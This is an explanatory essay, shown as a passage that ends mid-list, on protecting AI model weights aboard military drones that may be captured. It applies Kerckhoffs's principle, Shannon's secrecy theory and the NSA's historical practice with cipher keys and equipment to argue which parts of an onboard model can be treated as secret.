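# Separating keys from fielded hardware as a way to protect onboard AI models

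## Kerckhoffs's principle and the problem of a model carried on a machine

Armed forces now put AI models on drones, ground vehicles and missiles. An AI model is software whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers fitted to examples during training. On these machines it typically recognizes objects, matches the ground below to stored images, or steers the last part of an attack. Some of the machines, or platforms, end up where an opponent can collect them, and whoever protects the model then needs to know what the opponent has gained. The opponent may have little more than hardware that anyone can buy, or may have a working copy of the model to study while other platforms are still using it.

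In July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, crashed and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia after its onboard software had chosen the final target without a pilot. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that the small computers recovered from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted. Ukrainian investigators could therefore read the terrain images loaded for navigation and the code that specified which classes of object to attack. The article does not mention anyone copying the model's learned weights, but no encryption protected them either. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It is unclear whether the recovered code prompted this, but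 a list of target classes would help defenders decide which objects to disguise.

Encrypting the computer's storage is the obvious remedy, but whether it is enough depends on where the key is and what the computer has to do with the encrypted contents. Armies faced a version of this problem long before computers, with cipher equipment they expected to lose.

### A cipher that the enemy may capture

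The design rule for such equipment dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that an army's cipher must not depend on keeping the apparatus secret. Armies were then moving their orders onto the telegraph. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher system must stay secure even when the enemy has everything except the key, a short secret value needed to read the encrypted data.

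One of his own examples shows the parts of a cipher. A commander wants to send *Tournez les positions de l'ennemi* ("turn the enemy's positions"). This readable message is the plaintext. Sender and recipient have agreed on a word, *Champigny*, which is the key. The algorithm is the fixed procedure that they both follow:

1. Number the letters of the key by their place in the alphabet. In *Champigny* the A comes first, the C second, the G third and so on, which gives 2-4-1-6-8-5-3-7-9.
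2. Write out the alphabet in rows as long as the key, here nine letters: ABCDEFGHI, JKLMNOPQR, STUVWXYZ.
3. Rearrange each row in the order of the numbers and use the result as the substitute alphabet. The first row becomes BDAFHECGI, so that A turns into B, B into D and E into H.

Out comes VNSRQHY JHT LNTIVINQT FH JHQQHOI, the ciphertext. With *Orléans*, a key that Kerckhoffs uses for another message, the same three steps turn *Tournez* into RSUPNAY instead of VNSRQHY. An enemy who captures a sheet of paper with the three steps on it still lacks the word. (The cipher is a feeble one all the same, as Kerckhoffs goes on to show: E is so common in French that its substitute soon stands out.)

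For an army's permanent use he set six requirements:

1. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. The system must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
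6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone agreed on the last three requirements and that the dispute was over the first three. The second now bears his name. By "secret" he meant the material part of the system, its tables, code books and mechanical devices, and he expressly excluded the key. He argued that if a system needs secrecy and many officers hold it, any engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise it, even if nobody turns traitor. An army can therefore hardly give such a system to anyone below a commander-in-chief. He cited a case from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to give up its code dictionary and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and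 neighbouring countries could copy.

The third requirement concerns the key itself. Kerckhoffs thought commanders should never carry an object or document that would help the enemy read an intercepted dispatch, so the key has to be one they can memorize. It also has to be replaceable. Some of his contemporaries argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that resists for that long is good enough if the key changes often. Kerckhoffs disagreed. The commander of a besieged town may send the relieving army information that stays sensitive well beyond a day, and once the enemy has broken one dispatch, they can immediately read every later one under the same key. He called the ability to change keys essential but also "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, because nobody could count on carrying out the changes amid the mishaps of a long campaign. The same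 warning applies to plans that rely on replacing the key after a drone is captured.

Together, the two requirements let an army lose the apparatus without harm and recover from losing the key. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their introduction to an English reprint, remark that the ban on secret apparatus gets all the publicity and that people often forget the clause on replacing the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, generalizes from both requirements that every secret in a security system is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

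Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, gives perhaps the most usable version of the rule, which is that the thing to keep secret is whatever costs least to change after disclosure. If security rests on a secret hardware design, its exposure means developing and testing a new one and distributing it to every user, whereas a lost key means generating another and sending it out. The test applies to anything that somebody proposes to keep secret, including the contents of a drone's computer.

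### "The enemy knows the system"

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave the principle its best-known short form in 1949. Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, traces the wartime work behind it to a confidential report of 1945.

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, pictures a cipher as a machine with controls on it. The message goes in at one end, the ciphertext comes out at the other, and the setting of the controls is the key. In his notation each key *i* selects one transformation *T*ᵢ from a family of them, so that a message *M* becomes the ciphertext

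*E* = *T*ᵢ*M*

and a recipient who knows *i* applies the inverse to get the message back:

*M* = *T*ᵢ⁻¹*E*.

He then assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy has the whole family of transformations and knows how likely the sender is to pick each key. The enemy lacks only the setting of this particular machine.

Shannon gave two reasons for assuming that the enemy knows the cipher system, although real codebreakers often do not. First, an interceptor who is unsure which type of cipher was used can treat the type as the first part of the key and assign each possibility a probability, so the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and "in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. For a drone that flies over enemy territory, this may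 happen within days.

His limiting case helps in judging claims about captured machines. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy at all, because the enemy can apply the inverse of the only transformation. Suppose a manufacturer stores its models in an unusual file format, the same on every unit, and claims that this protects them. The format has no secret key, so once someone works it out from one captured unit, they can read the models on every other unit.

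Kerckhoffs's principle does not require designers to publish their designs. Guillot says this explicitly and notes that armed forces still keep their methods secret. He also points out that Kerckhoffs ended his 1883 article by praising a new cipher device that met all his requirements, including that it need not be kept secret, but declined to describe it for reasons of propriety. Publication does have a benefit, because a method that many outside cryptanalysts have failed to break deserves more trust than one nobody has tried to break. A designer can keep the design secret and still follow the principle, as long as the claimed security would hold if the design were disclosed.

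Following the principle does not make a weak cipher strong either. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with a randomly chosen substitute has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, but Shannon estimated that about 50 letters of ciphertext are usually enough to leave only one plausible reading. A small secret key can protect a much larger secret only if the algorithm is good, which is why Kerckhoffs put indecipherability first on his list of requirements.

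### Weights, inference and the need to carry the model

An AI model's weights are its learned numbers. Together with the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts connect, they determine what the model does. Most models that recognize objects in images are neural networks, built from many simple units that multiply and add. For example, a unit with the weights 2 and −1, given the inputs 3 and 4, computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and passes the result to other units. An image recognizer chains millions of such steps to turn the brightness of the pixels into a score for each class of object.

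Training sets the model's weights and normally happens in advance on much larger computers. Inference is running the finished model on new input. A platform usually only needs to do inference, so a computer that costs a few hundred dollars can be enough.

A drone cannot rely on sending a photograph to a data centre and waiting for the answer, as a telephone can. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*, which draws on the same New York Times investigation, explains that earlier AI-guided drones generally kept a pilot to confirm the target and used AI mainly in the final part of the flight, to cope with radio jamming. According to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* (2026), a republished news report, the Nvidia module is attractive because it runs AI without a permanent connection to outside servers, in places where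 jamming disrupts both radio links and satellite navigation. The designer may also want no link at all. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew with about half a dozen others, and Ukrainian air defence officials told the New York Times, as Tom's Hardware relays, that none of them emitted radio traffic. A drone that emits no radio traffic cannot send its camera images to a distant computer for analysis, so the model's weights have to be on board before launch, and they will still be on board if the drone comes down where an adversary can recover it.

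On board, a model's weights exist in two states that need different protection. Stored data sits in the platform's permanent memory, whether or not the power is on. Data in use is what the processor is working with at a given moment, in its working memory and internal circuits. Encryption at rest protects stored data only until the device decrypts it for use. Had the Molniya's storage been encrypted and the key kept off the module, the investigators would have recovered ciphertext from the wreck. The same encryption would not protect weights already decrypted in the memory of a platform captured while still running.

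Three more terms concern protection during use. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the device, including its operating system. Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of its identity and the software it is running. A key holder might require this proof before releasing the key to the device. A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as power use or radio emission, that reveals secret data.

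Shannon's diagram of a secrecy system shows the problem with applying the cipher solution to an onboard model. In the diagram, the enemy intercepts ciphertext between the two ends, while the key travels by a route that the enemy supposedly cannot intercept, such as a messenger. An opponent who captures a platform has instead captured the receiving end, where the key and ciphertext come together to produce the plaintext.

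An officer can also burn a dispatch after reading it and acting on it, whereas the platform needs its weights again for every camera frame, in a form that the arithmetic can use. If ordinary encryption had turned the weights 2 and −1 into 7 and 5, the small unit described above would have output 41 instead of 2, and the error would have spread through every later calculation that used the result. To recognize anything, a device must therefore have either plaintext weights, meaning unencrypted ones, or a transformed version from which its hardware still gets the right answers. In principle, anyone who gains full control of the device can use whatever it holds to run the model too.

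## How military cipher equipment is designed to survive capture

A working cipher radio holds a key and receives the traffic that key decrypts, so whoever has the radio can listen in. Armed forces accept this and ensure that the key in any one radio decrypts little traffic and soon goes out of use.

The most detailed public account of how cipher equipment is designed to survive capture comes from David Boak, who lectured to new employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), which supplies American forces with ciphers and tries to break foreign ones. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973) explains codes, keys and machines from the beginning. Its second volume (Boak, 1981) reviews how the equipment had fared with its users. Both volumes were secret until the NSA released parts of them in 2008, and a review panel released more in 2015.

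The practice comes down to six steps, each of which limits a different kind of damage:

1. Build a machine whose loss is tolerable. This limits what the enemy learns from the hardware alone.
2. Deliver the keys separately, so that somebody who steals a shipment of machines cannot use them to read traffic.
3. Load the key with a fill device, a portable electronic store that plugs into the machine. This limits how many people handle keys in readable form.
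4. Restrict each key to one net (a group of stations that need to talk to each other) and to one cryptoperiod, the time during which the key is in use. This limits how much traffic a lost key opens.
5. Zeroize the machine, meaning erase its keys, when capture threatens. This limits what the enemy finds inside.
6. After a loss, give every other station on the net a new key. This limits how long the enemy can go on reading.

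### A machine that the army can afford to lose

The KL-7, a cipher machine that US and NATO forces began using widely in 1955, shows how a designer separates what stays the same from what changes. It encrypted text with a row of rotors, which are wheels with scrambled wiring inside. Pressing a letter sent a current through the rotors to produce a different letter. Some of the rotors then turned, so the current for the next letter took another path.

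Boak illustrates the key with a bank of five rotors. The rotors can be placed in 5! = 120 orders, and each can start in any of 26 positions, so there are 120 × 26⁵, or about 1.4 billion, starting arrangements, only one of which decrypts a given message. On the KL-7, operators reassembled and rearranged the rotors every day according to a printed key list, while the wiring inside the rotors stayed the same for a year or more. An enemy who captured the machine with all its rotors still needed that day's key list.

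Two other features of the KL-7 limited the damage from losing a machine. Users could remove the classified parts and lock them away, so the rest of the machine needed no guard. They could also rewire the rotors by hand, whereas earlier machines had soldered wires that were slow and expensive to change. By Guillot's test, this made even the rarely changed part of the KL-7 an improvement.

Designers have to assume that the enemy will capture the machine in working order. Boak describes a helicopter that crashed in Vietnam and burned down to little more than slag, but its voice encryption unit ran perfectly once technicians recovered and cleaned it. Another encryption unit, on a missile fired at the White Sands range, still worked after engineers dug it out of an eight-foot hole. Equipment tough enough for combat is also hard to destroy on purpose. Smashing it could stop it working without preventing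 the enemy from reconstructing the circuits. NSA engineers developed and successfully tested tiny explosive charges to wreck selected points on a circuit board, but the agency stopped the project because of the cost and because few people saw the need.

Erasing the key is much easier than destroying the equipment, because the key is small and stored in a known place. But someone still has to erase it in time, or the equipment has to do so automatically, and Boak reports that early attempts at automatic zeroizing were disappointing. During the Iranian revolution, staff at one US installation had to leave behind two types of cipher equipment that were still keyed and running.

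### Getting the key into the machine

For decades the key arrived as paper: printed lists, punched cards or punched tape. Clerks and couriers handled it at every stage, and any of them could photograph it. VINSON, a voice encryption unit for tactical radios that the NSA was fielding around 1980, was meant to end this. Boak describes how it should have worked on a net of ten to twenty radios:

1. A key generator at the net's control station produces a separate key for each radio.
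2. The operator brings the radio to the control station, or a courier visits with a loaded fill device (Boak's name for it is "electronic transfer device").
3. The radio stores its own key for about a month. Its only purpose is to protect new traffic keys on their way to that radio.
4. From then on, the control station sends the traffic keys over the air. Nobody at the radio's end has a tape or a loaded fill device to look after.

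The concept worked in trials but failed in ordinary use. Forty years of instruction had taught soldiers never to leave a key in an unattended machine, so they zeroized their radios every evening, kept a key tape or a loaded fill device overnight, and reloaded the key in the morning. Most locations therefore still had the readable key that the designers had wanted to remove. The NSA expected about 140,000 machines suited to remote keying, and their users ordered about 46,000 fill devices, or one for every three machines. The agency had hoped for no more than one for every ten. It also expected to supply tens of thousands of rolls of key tape, each holding a month's settings. An enemy who captures a radio and one of these rolls gets the keys for the rest of the month.

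Losing a key that is not yet in use does much less harm than losing one that is, provided the owner knows about the loss. In 1965 a courier aircraft crashed with about a ton of cryptographic material on board. Boak judges that the crash caused a good deal of expense and confusion but had a negligible effect on security, because the NSA never put the missing keys into effect.

### Nets and cryptoperiods

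Boak calls the fourth step "compartmentation" when it divides keys by user and "supersession" when it divides them by time. An artillery unit in the Pacific and a similar one in Europe might use identical procedures but never the same key, so a loss in one theatre did no harm in the other. Most keys lasted 24 hours, though some codes changed every six hours and others ran for three days or more. Boak writes that these divisions make the idea of somebody "breaking the U.S. code" nonsense, since there were thousands of separate systems, all changing frequently.

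How short a cryptoperiod has to be depends partly on how long the traffic stays sensitive. At the low end, Boak gives the example of a code that an artillery spotter uses to name a target. Once the shell has landed, the spotter no longer cares whether anyone can read the message. The high end is top secret messages that have to resist attack for as long as anyone can imagine. The NSA's stated aim was to make reading a message cost the enemy more than the message was worth.

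The size of a net matters because every additional holder is another place to lose the key. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* holders loses it is then

1 − 0.999ᴺ

which comes to 1% for 10 holders, 9.5% for 100 and 33% for 400. The NSA had no such figure for the true risk, but Boak writes that it felt comfortable with about 250 to 400 holders. It tolerated a few much larger nets. The largest had 5,945 copies of one key, and at the same assumed rate somebody would lose a copy almost every day (99.7%).

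That largest net belonged to the KI-1A, a device that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly. The NSA could accept a net of that size because an enemy who wants to pass as a friend needs the key while it is valid. The agency did not mind if the old key became public one minute after the change. A key that protects the content of messages stays valuable for longer, because the enemy may have recorded the messages.

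### A net of 100 radios loses one at noon

A hypothetical net of 100 radios uses a single traffic key, which changes at midnight. At noon the enemy captures a radio that is switched on and loaded with the key, and can extract the key. Each radio sends two messages an hour, about 200 in total. The other stations notice the loss and switch to a new key at 3 p.m.

| Traffic | Messages | Can the enemy read it? |
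|---|---|---|
| Yesterday and earlier | | No, if those messages used other keys and the radio no longer holds them |
| Today, midnight to noon | 2,400 | Only the messages the enemy recorded |
| Today, noon to 3 p.m. | 600 | Yes, live or from recordings |
| Today, 3 p.m. to midnight | 1,800 | No, if the enemy could not intercept the new key |
| Tomorrow onwards | | No, if tomorrow's key was not in the radio or captured with it |
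| Other nets | | No, if they use other keys |

The total therefore depends mostly on how much traffic the enemy had recorded before the capture. An enemy who had recorded nothing gets at most 600 messages. One who had recorded half of the morning's traffic gets 1,800, and one who had recorded all of it gets 3,000. An emergency change of key doesn't protect the recorded morning messages, since the enemy already has both the ciphertext and its key. If the key changed weekly, recordings going back to the start of the week would be exposed. Changing it every six hours would keep everything sent before 6 a.m. safe.

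How much the enemy can read that afternoon depends on how soon the defenders notice the loss and replace the key. If nobody notices, the enemy reads all 2,400 messages sent between noon and midnight, when the scheduled key change shuts them out. Replacing the key sooner means reaching 99 stations, some perhaps in the middle of a fight, which is the difficulty Kerckhoffs warned of. If all 100 radios shared one key for receiving new keys over the air, the captured radio could decrypt the replacement too. In the VINSON scheme, each radio has its own key for this purpose, so the control station can send the new traffic key to the other 99 and leave out the missing one.

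Until 3 p.m. the enemy can also transmit. Boak explains that encryption also serves as proof of identity, because a message decrypts properly only if its sender had the key, and normally only friendly stations have it. Someone speaking through the captured radio would therefore pass as friendly. Boak also quotes a captured Viet Cong document on impersonation over unencrypted nets, which describes calling in an enemy's artillery on that enemy's own troops.

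Ten separate nets of ten radios would have limited the loss to a tenth of the traffic, but radios on different nets could not have communicated securely with each other.

### The crypto-ignition key

Soldiers who removed the key from the radio every night had to store it somewhere. An alternative is to leave the key in the machine but make it unusable without a small device, called a crypto-ignition key, that the user takes home like a car key. In the NSA's early version, this device held a random sequence of 128 bits, different for each user.

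When the user pulls it out, the machine combines its own key with the random sequence by addition modulo 2, a bit-by-bit operation that gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If *K* is the machine's key and *C* is the sequence on the ignition key, the machine keeps only

*S* = *K* ⊕ *C*

and recovers its key when the user plugs the device back in:

*K* = *S* ⊕ *C*.

As an example with four bits instead of 128, suppose the key *K* is 1011 and the random number *C* on the ignition key is 0110. The machine stores their XOR, 1101. Somebody who steals only the machine learns nothing about *K*, because any of the sixteen possible keys could have produced 1101 with a different *C*. Somebody who steals only the ignition key has a random number. A thief with both can XOR the two values to get 1011.

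A thief could also copy the ignition key and return it before its owner noticed. The STU-II, a secure telephone, guarded against this by writing a new random sequence to the key each time the user removed it and plugged it back in. A copy made overnight therefore stopped working once the owner plugged in the original the next morning. If the thief used the copy first, the telephone changed the sequence and the owner's key stopped working, so the owner knew that somebody had broken in.

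The STU-III, the desk telephone that US government offices and contractors used for secret calls from 1987, spread the idea far beyond cipher specialists. Its ignition key was a piece of plastic in the shape of a door key, with a memory chip inside. The chip held the value that unlocked the telephone's own key. The telephone held that key in encrypted form, along with the cipher itself. The consequences of a theft were as follows:

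- Someone who took only the telephone could make ordinary calls with it and examine the hardware, but could not make or receive a secure call.
- Someone who took only the plastic key had a value that fitted one telephone somewhere else. The owner could delete it from the telephone and make another.
- Someone who took both could make secure calls in the owner's name until the central key facility listed that telephone's key as compromised.

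The two telephones also agreed on a new key for each call, so a thief who stole the pair did not get a traffic key shared by a hundred other users, like the one in the captured radio in the example above.

An ignition key protects a machine that is switched off while its user is elsewhere. If the enemy captures the telephone with the plastic key still in the slot, they have both parts needed to unlock it.

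### Why the NSA kept some machines secret anyway

If security rests on the key, an unkeyed cipher machine in principle needs no protection. The NSA still protected its machines, and for most of its history it classified them. Protection was even stricter for an earlier American machine, SIGABA, which carried high-level US traffic in the Second World War. SIGABA used one set of rotors to encipher the message and others only to make the first set turn irregularly. It had daily keys, and there is no evidence that Germany or Japan ever broke it. The US Army nevertheless kept the machines in safes under guard, with incendiary charges to destroy them. When thieves took a truck carrying a SIGABA in Colmar, France, in February 1945, the army searched for weeks until it found the safes in a river. The search makes sense for a machine that the army expected to use for years and could not quickly replace.

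Boak lists the reasons the NSA gave for such caution in later decades. Apart from true one-time systems, in which the key is random, as long as the message and never reused, nobody had proved any of the NSA's ciphers secure. They had withstood every attack the agency's own analysts could think of, but Soviet analysts might be better. An attacker must first find out how the machine works, so keeping it secret delays the attack. Stolen keys may also be useless to an enemy who has neither the machine nor its design. Finally, the NSA also read foreign messages, and a country that studied a good American machine might improve its own, making its messages harder to read.

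Opponents of classification replied that designers already assumed the enemy would get the machine. The NSA answered that the loss was not certain, might come late, and would at first benefit one or two of about 160 countries. All the arguments for classification are that it gains time or adds a second barrier, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

Classification also changed how people treated the equipment. During a large exercise in Europe in 1974, the NSA had counter-intelligence teams try to get at least thirty minutes alone with radios and cipher units. One team targeted army units equipped with NESTOR, a classified voice encryption device. Within a few weeks it had obtained dozens of radios, sometimes along with the jeep, but only one NESTOR, in a guarded motor pool during a snowstorm. A second team looked for KI-1A cipher units on aircraft and succeeded at three air bases in a row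 before somebody checked its credentials. On the aircraft, the cipher unit was no better protected than the radio next to it. A computer bolted into a drone is closer to the aircraft case, since in the field it gets only the protection the drone gets.

### Controlled Cryptographic Items

Users had wanted unclassified equipment since the 1950s because classified hardware is awkward to ship, store and repair. A 1973 national instruction partly met this demand by emphasizing the protection of keys and creating a category of equipment that was unclassified when it contained no key, though still controlled. Boak calls these "Controlled COMSEC Items" (COMSEC is short for communications security).

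In the first trial of the new rules, the NSA issued early models of VINSON and of PARKHILL, a voice scrambler, and within months chips and whole units had gone missing. Users had demonstrated the equipment to boy scouts and wives' clubs. When the agency complained, almost everyone asked why the equipment was not classified if losing it did so much harm. The agency then considered making each soldier personally responsible for cipher units, as soldiers are for rifles, but found that the armed forces could not account for many thousands of their rifles. By 1981 it had dropped the plan to make most tactical equipment unclassified.

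The category returned in 1985 as the Controlled Cryptographic Item, and much of the cipher equipment that US forces carry now belongs to it. An unkeyed unit is unclassified, so an ordinary technician can handle it, and losing one does not expose any messages. Its holders must still track it by serial number, restrict access to it and report its loss. Once someone loads a key, the unit needs the same protection as the key. Controlling unkeyed units without classifying them fits the reasons above, since the enemy will probably get a machine at some point, but there is no need to make it easy to get one early or to get many.

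### Did fear of capture keep NESTOR out of use?

Cipher equipment protects communications only if soldiers take it with them and use it. The United States had more than 30,000 NESTOR units in 1970, during the war in Vietnam, but the best estimates were that only about one in ten was in use. A popular explanation was that people feared losing classified equipment would hurt their careers, so they thought it safer to leave it at home.

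Boak thought this was a myth. NSA staff visited about a hundred locations and found no sign that anyone had been reluctant to carry the keys, which were usually more highly classified than the machines. US forces lost 1,001 NESTOR units in the war, mostly in downed aircraft and helicopters, and the agency could find no one who had been disciplined for losing one. The KW-7, a teleprinter cipher machine with the same classification, was popular as far forward as there was electricity to run it.

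The US Pacific Command also questioned about 800 people who had come across the equipment. One question was whether concern about loss or compromise restricted their use of it in combat or other dangerous circumstances:

| | To a considerable degree | To a moderate degree | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.7% | 16.3% | 75.9% |
| Army | 13.6% | 25.9% | 60.5% |
| Navy | 2.6% | 13.0% | 84.4% |
| Air Force | 2.9% | 0.8% | 96.2% |
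| Marines | 17.9% | 20.5% | 61.5% |

Three-quarters said no, which supports Boak. But among soldiers and marines, who were the most likely to carry the equipment on foot, nearly four in ten reported at least a moderate effect (only 39 marines answered). When asked to rank the factors that might make a responsible person leave the equipment behind, 266 of 490 respondents put first the possibility that the enemy would recover the machine with its keys and read US traffic. Only 45 put their own careers first. So some troops did fear capture of the equipment, more because of the keys than because of punishment, but this fear cannot explain why nine out of ten units were idle.

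The equipment had many other faults. It shortened radio range by 10% or more unless technicians had tuned the radios perfectly. Pilots had to wait up to three-fifths of a second after pressing the button before they could speak, though most remembered the wait as about three seconds. The infantry version weighed about 54 pounds with its radio and batteries, and cables to connect the equipment to radios were in short supply. On the survey's question about operational disadvantages, the most common complaint was that users couldn't talk in cipher to every station they wanted to reach, with 223 responses, compared with 13 about the physical security rules.

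The fourth step partly caused that complaint, because the rules on net size had divided South Vietnam into many NESTOR nets with different keys. The NSA first allowed about 250 holders per net, then 400, and eventually accepted a single country-wide net for aircraft because they might turn up anywhere. More users could then talk to each other, but each captured aircraft radio exposed more traffic.

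### What the practice depends on

Separating keys from the machines does not help if somebody sells the keys to the enemy. The Soviet Union could read KW-7 traffic because it had captured machines and also bought keys from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. Boak, writing before Walker's arrest, thought it much safer for a hostile government to bribe or recruit a cleared insider than to break into a guarded building. He cites an employee of the contractor TRW who had sold both keying material and photographs of a machine's circuits in about a dozen transactions. Shorter cryptoperiods do not protect against a seller who hands over each new batch of keys.

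Somebody also has to notice the loss and judge it correctly. The NSA often had 24 hours or less to make a first assessment, sometimes based on little more than newspaper reports and its own records of which keys each site held. Boak says these first assessments were usually wrong, and were too optimistic as often as too pessimistic. The safe course is to replace the key before the facts are known, which is practical only if the key is easy to replace.

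Cipher equipment protects messages only if the cipher works as designed and the key is actually in place. Operators once ran a rotor machine called GORGON all day before one of them noticed that the familiar clunking was absent, lifted the lid and found no rotors inside. The operators at the other end had forgotten their rotors too, so they received readable text and assumed it had been decrypted.

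Encryption protects only the information that is encrypted. In the late 1960s North Vietnam was shooting down many of the American reconnaissance drones over its territory, apparently because it could read or analyse the planning messages for the flights. Losses fell sharply as soon as the Americans put a secure cipher machine at each end of the link that carried these messages. A few months later losses rose again, although no key had leaked. Investigators concluded that the enemy was now recognizing the radio call signs of the aircraft that launched the drones.

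Finally, erasing or replacing a short key is enough only if the captured machine holds little else of value. A voice radio holds almost nothing else that is secret, because it does not store the conversations it has decrypted and future messages have not been sent yet.

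## Deciding which part of an onboard model is the secret

A drone's computer usually holds much more of value than a voice radio does. Besides any keys, it holds the model's architecture and weights, the code that runs them, maps, and some record of what the drone should attack. Kerckhoffs's principle distinguishes a machine that an army can lose without compromising security, a key that it must keep secret, and a message that the key protects. It is not obvious which of these the weights resemble. If they are like the machine, the owner can leave them unencrypted. If they are like the key, they should never be aboard a platform that an opponent might recover. If they are like the message, the owner can encrypt them and protect the key instead.

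### Weights as the machine

An army that flies cheap drones in large numbers will lose some of them intact, probably within days, so it makes sense to follow Shannon's advice and assume that the enemy knows the system. There are good reasons to think the army can tolerate losing the model. Many onboard recognizers start from a published architecture and published weights, which the owner trains further on its own images, so much of the captured model was never secret. The model also goes out of date as targets move, change colour or disappear under netting, so the owner has to retrain it anyway. Users of the KL-7 could likewise change its rotor wiring when they had to.

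An army could tolerate losing a KL-7 cipher machine because the enemy still needed that day's key list. A captured model has no equivalent of that list, since an opponent who has the architecture and the plaintext weights needs nothing else to run it. Such a model is Shannon's limiting case, a system with only one possible key.

Treating the weights as the machine therefore means accepting their disclosure. That can be sensible if the owner has checked that the drone would still be useful against someone who had studied its model. One way to check is to give a test team the weights for a month and let it design camouflage. Without a check like this, the owner is only assuming that the loss is tolerable.

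### Weights as the key

The case for treating weights as a key is partly mathematical. In Shannon's account, a cipher is a family of transformations, and the key selects one of them. An AI model can be written in the same way. If *x* is the camera image and *y* the list of scores, then

*y* = *f*(*x*; *w*)

where the architecture *f* is a family of possible functions and the weights *w* select one. The opponent may well know *f*, since researchers publish most architectures. By a strict application of Kerckhoffs's principle, *w* is then the only secret, and the owner should guard it as the NSA guarded its keys. Companies that offer their largest models only through their own servers act on something like this view.

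The trouble is that weights have almost none of the properties that make a key easy to protect:

| | Cipher key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Typically 128 or 256 bits | Millions to billions of numbers |
| Randomness | Every value is equally likely | Learned, so similar training data produce similar behaviour |
| Cost of replacement | Generating a random number and distributing it | Collecting data, training, testing and distributing the result |
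| Identical copies | One net, or one platform | Usually every platform of the same type |
| Must it be readable on the platform? | Only during encryption or decryption | For as long as the model runs |
| Does replacement undo a disclosure? | It protects new traffic, but not old traffic that the enemy recorded | No, and a new model helps only as far as it differs from the old one |

A fairly small recognizer might have 10 million weights of 16 bits each, or 160 million bits in total. That is 1.25 million times the size of a 128-bit key. A designer can put the key in a small protected chip or in a soldier's pocket, but has to keep the weights in ordinary storage and memory.

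A less obvious consequence of the difference in randomness is that approximate weights are often good enough, while a key that is wrong in a single bit decrypts nothing. The small unit from the first section, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, had an output of 2. Changing the first weight to 2.01 makes the output 2.03, a difference that would rarely change an image recognizer's result. An opponent therefore does not need the exact weights, and might train a passable substitute on images of the same targets.

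The same similarity is a problem for the owner after a model is lost. A replacement trained to find the same vehicles will behave much like the lost model, whereas a new random key is unrelated to the old one. Inputs designed to fool one image recognizer often fool another trained for the same job. Even after paying for a full training run, the owner may therefore be flying a model that the opponent partly understands.

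Guillot's test is to keep secret whatever costs least to change. The weights are among the most expensive things on board to replace, so the test also counts against relying on their secrecy. And an attack drone makes a one-way trip, so its owner can't guarantee that the weights won't be captured. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation into the Zaporizhzhia attack, some of the Russian AI drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

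### Weights as the message

The weights fit the part of the message much better. A message may be long, anything but random, and the same for many recipients. In Shannon's notation, let *W* be the weights, and let each platform have its own short key. The owner stores

*E*₁ = *T*₁*W*

on the first platform,

*E*₂ = *T*₂*W*

on the second, and so on. All the platforms carry the same model, but each holds a different ciphertext. Somebody who takes the storage out of the first platform without its key has a file that looks like random numbers. The secret that protects the model is again small, random and cheap to replace, and the opponent may know everything else, including the cipher.

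This is the right way to think about weights in storage, but it no longer applies when the platform has to read the weights, as it does to process every camera frame. A model also stays sensitive for at least as long as any platform in the fleet uses it, unlike the message from Boak's artillery spotter, which no longer mattered once the shell landed.

Separate keys also achieve less than they do on a radio network. Different nets carry different messages, so the loss of one key exposes only one net's traffic. When platforms all carry the same model, an opponent who decrypts one copy has the model stored on all the others. Separate keys still prevent one stolen key from decrypting the model in every wrecked platform, and they affect how likely a fleet is to lose the model at all.

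### Why a new key does not take back a disclosure

Suppose the opponent obtains both *E*₁ and the first platform's key, and so computes

*W* = *T*₁⁻¹*E*₁.

The owner learns of the loss and gives every surviving platform a new key. The second platform now stores *T*₉*W* in place of *T*₂*W*. The opponent cannot decrypt the new file but has no reason to try, because decrypting it would only give *W*, which the opponent already has.

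A radio net recovers from a lost key because the new key will protect messages that have not been sent yet. In general, a new key protects only what the opponent has not already read. If a fleet's model has been disclosed, a new key protects only what differs between that model and the next one.

Suppose an opponent captures a platform on 1 March, the owner replaces all the keys on 2 March, and a retrained model reaches the fleet on 1 May. If the platform was a radio, the opponent stops reading new traffic on 2 March. If it was a drone and the opponent extracted the weights, the opponent has an exact copy of the fleet's current model for 61 days, and replacing the keys does not shorten that period. After 1 May the copy is out of date but probably still informative.

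New keys are still worth having in some circumstances, depending on what the opponent has got hold of:

- The key but no encrypted weights. Changing the key quickly means that the next platform the opponent captures will not open with the stolen one. Any wreck that used the old key and is already in the opponent's hands will.
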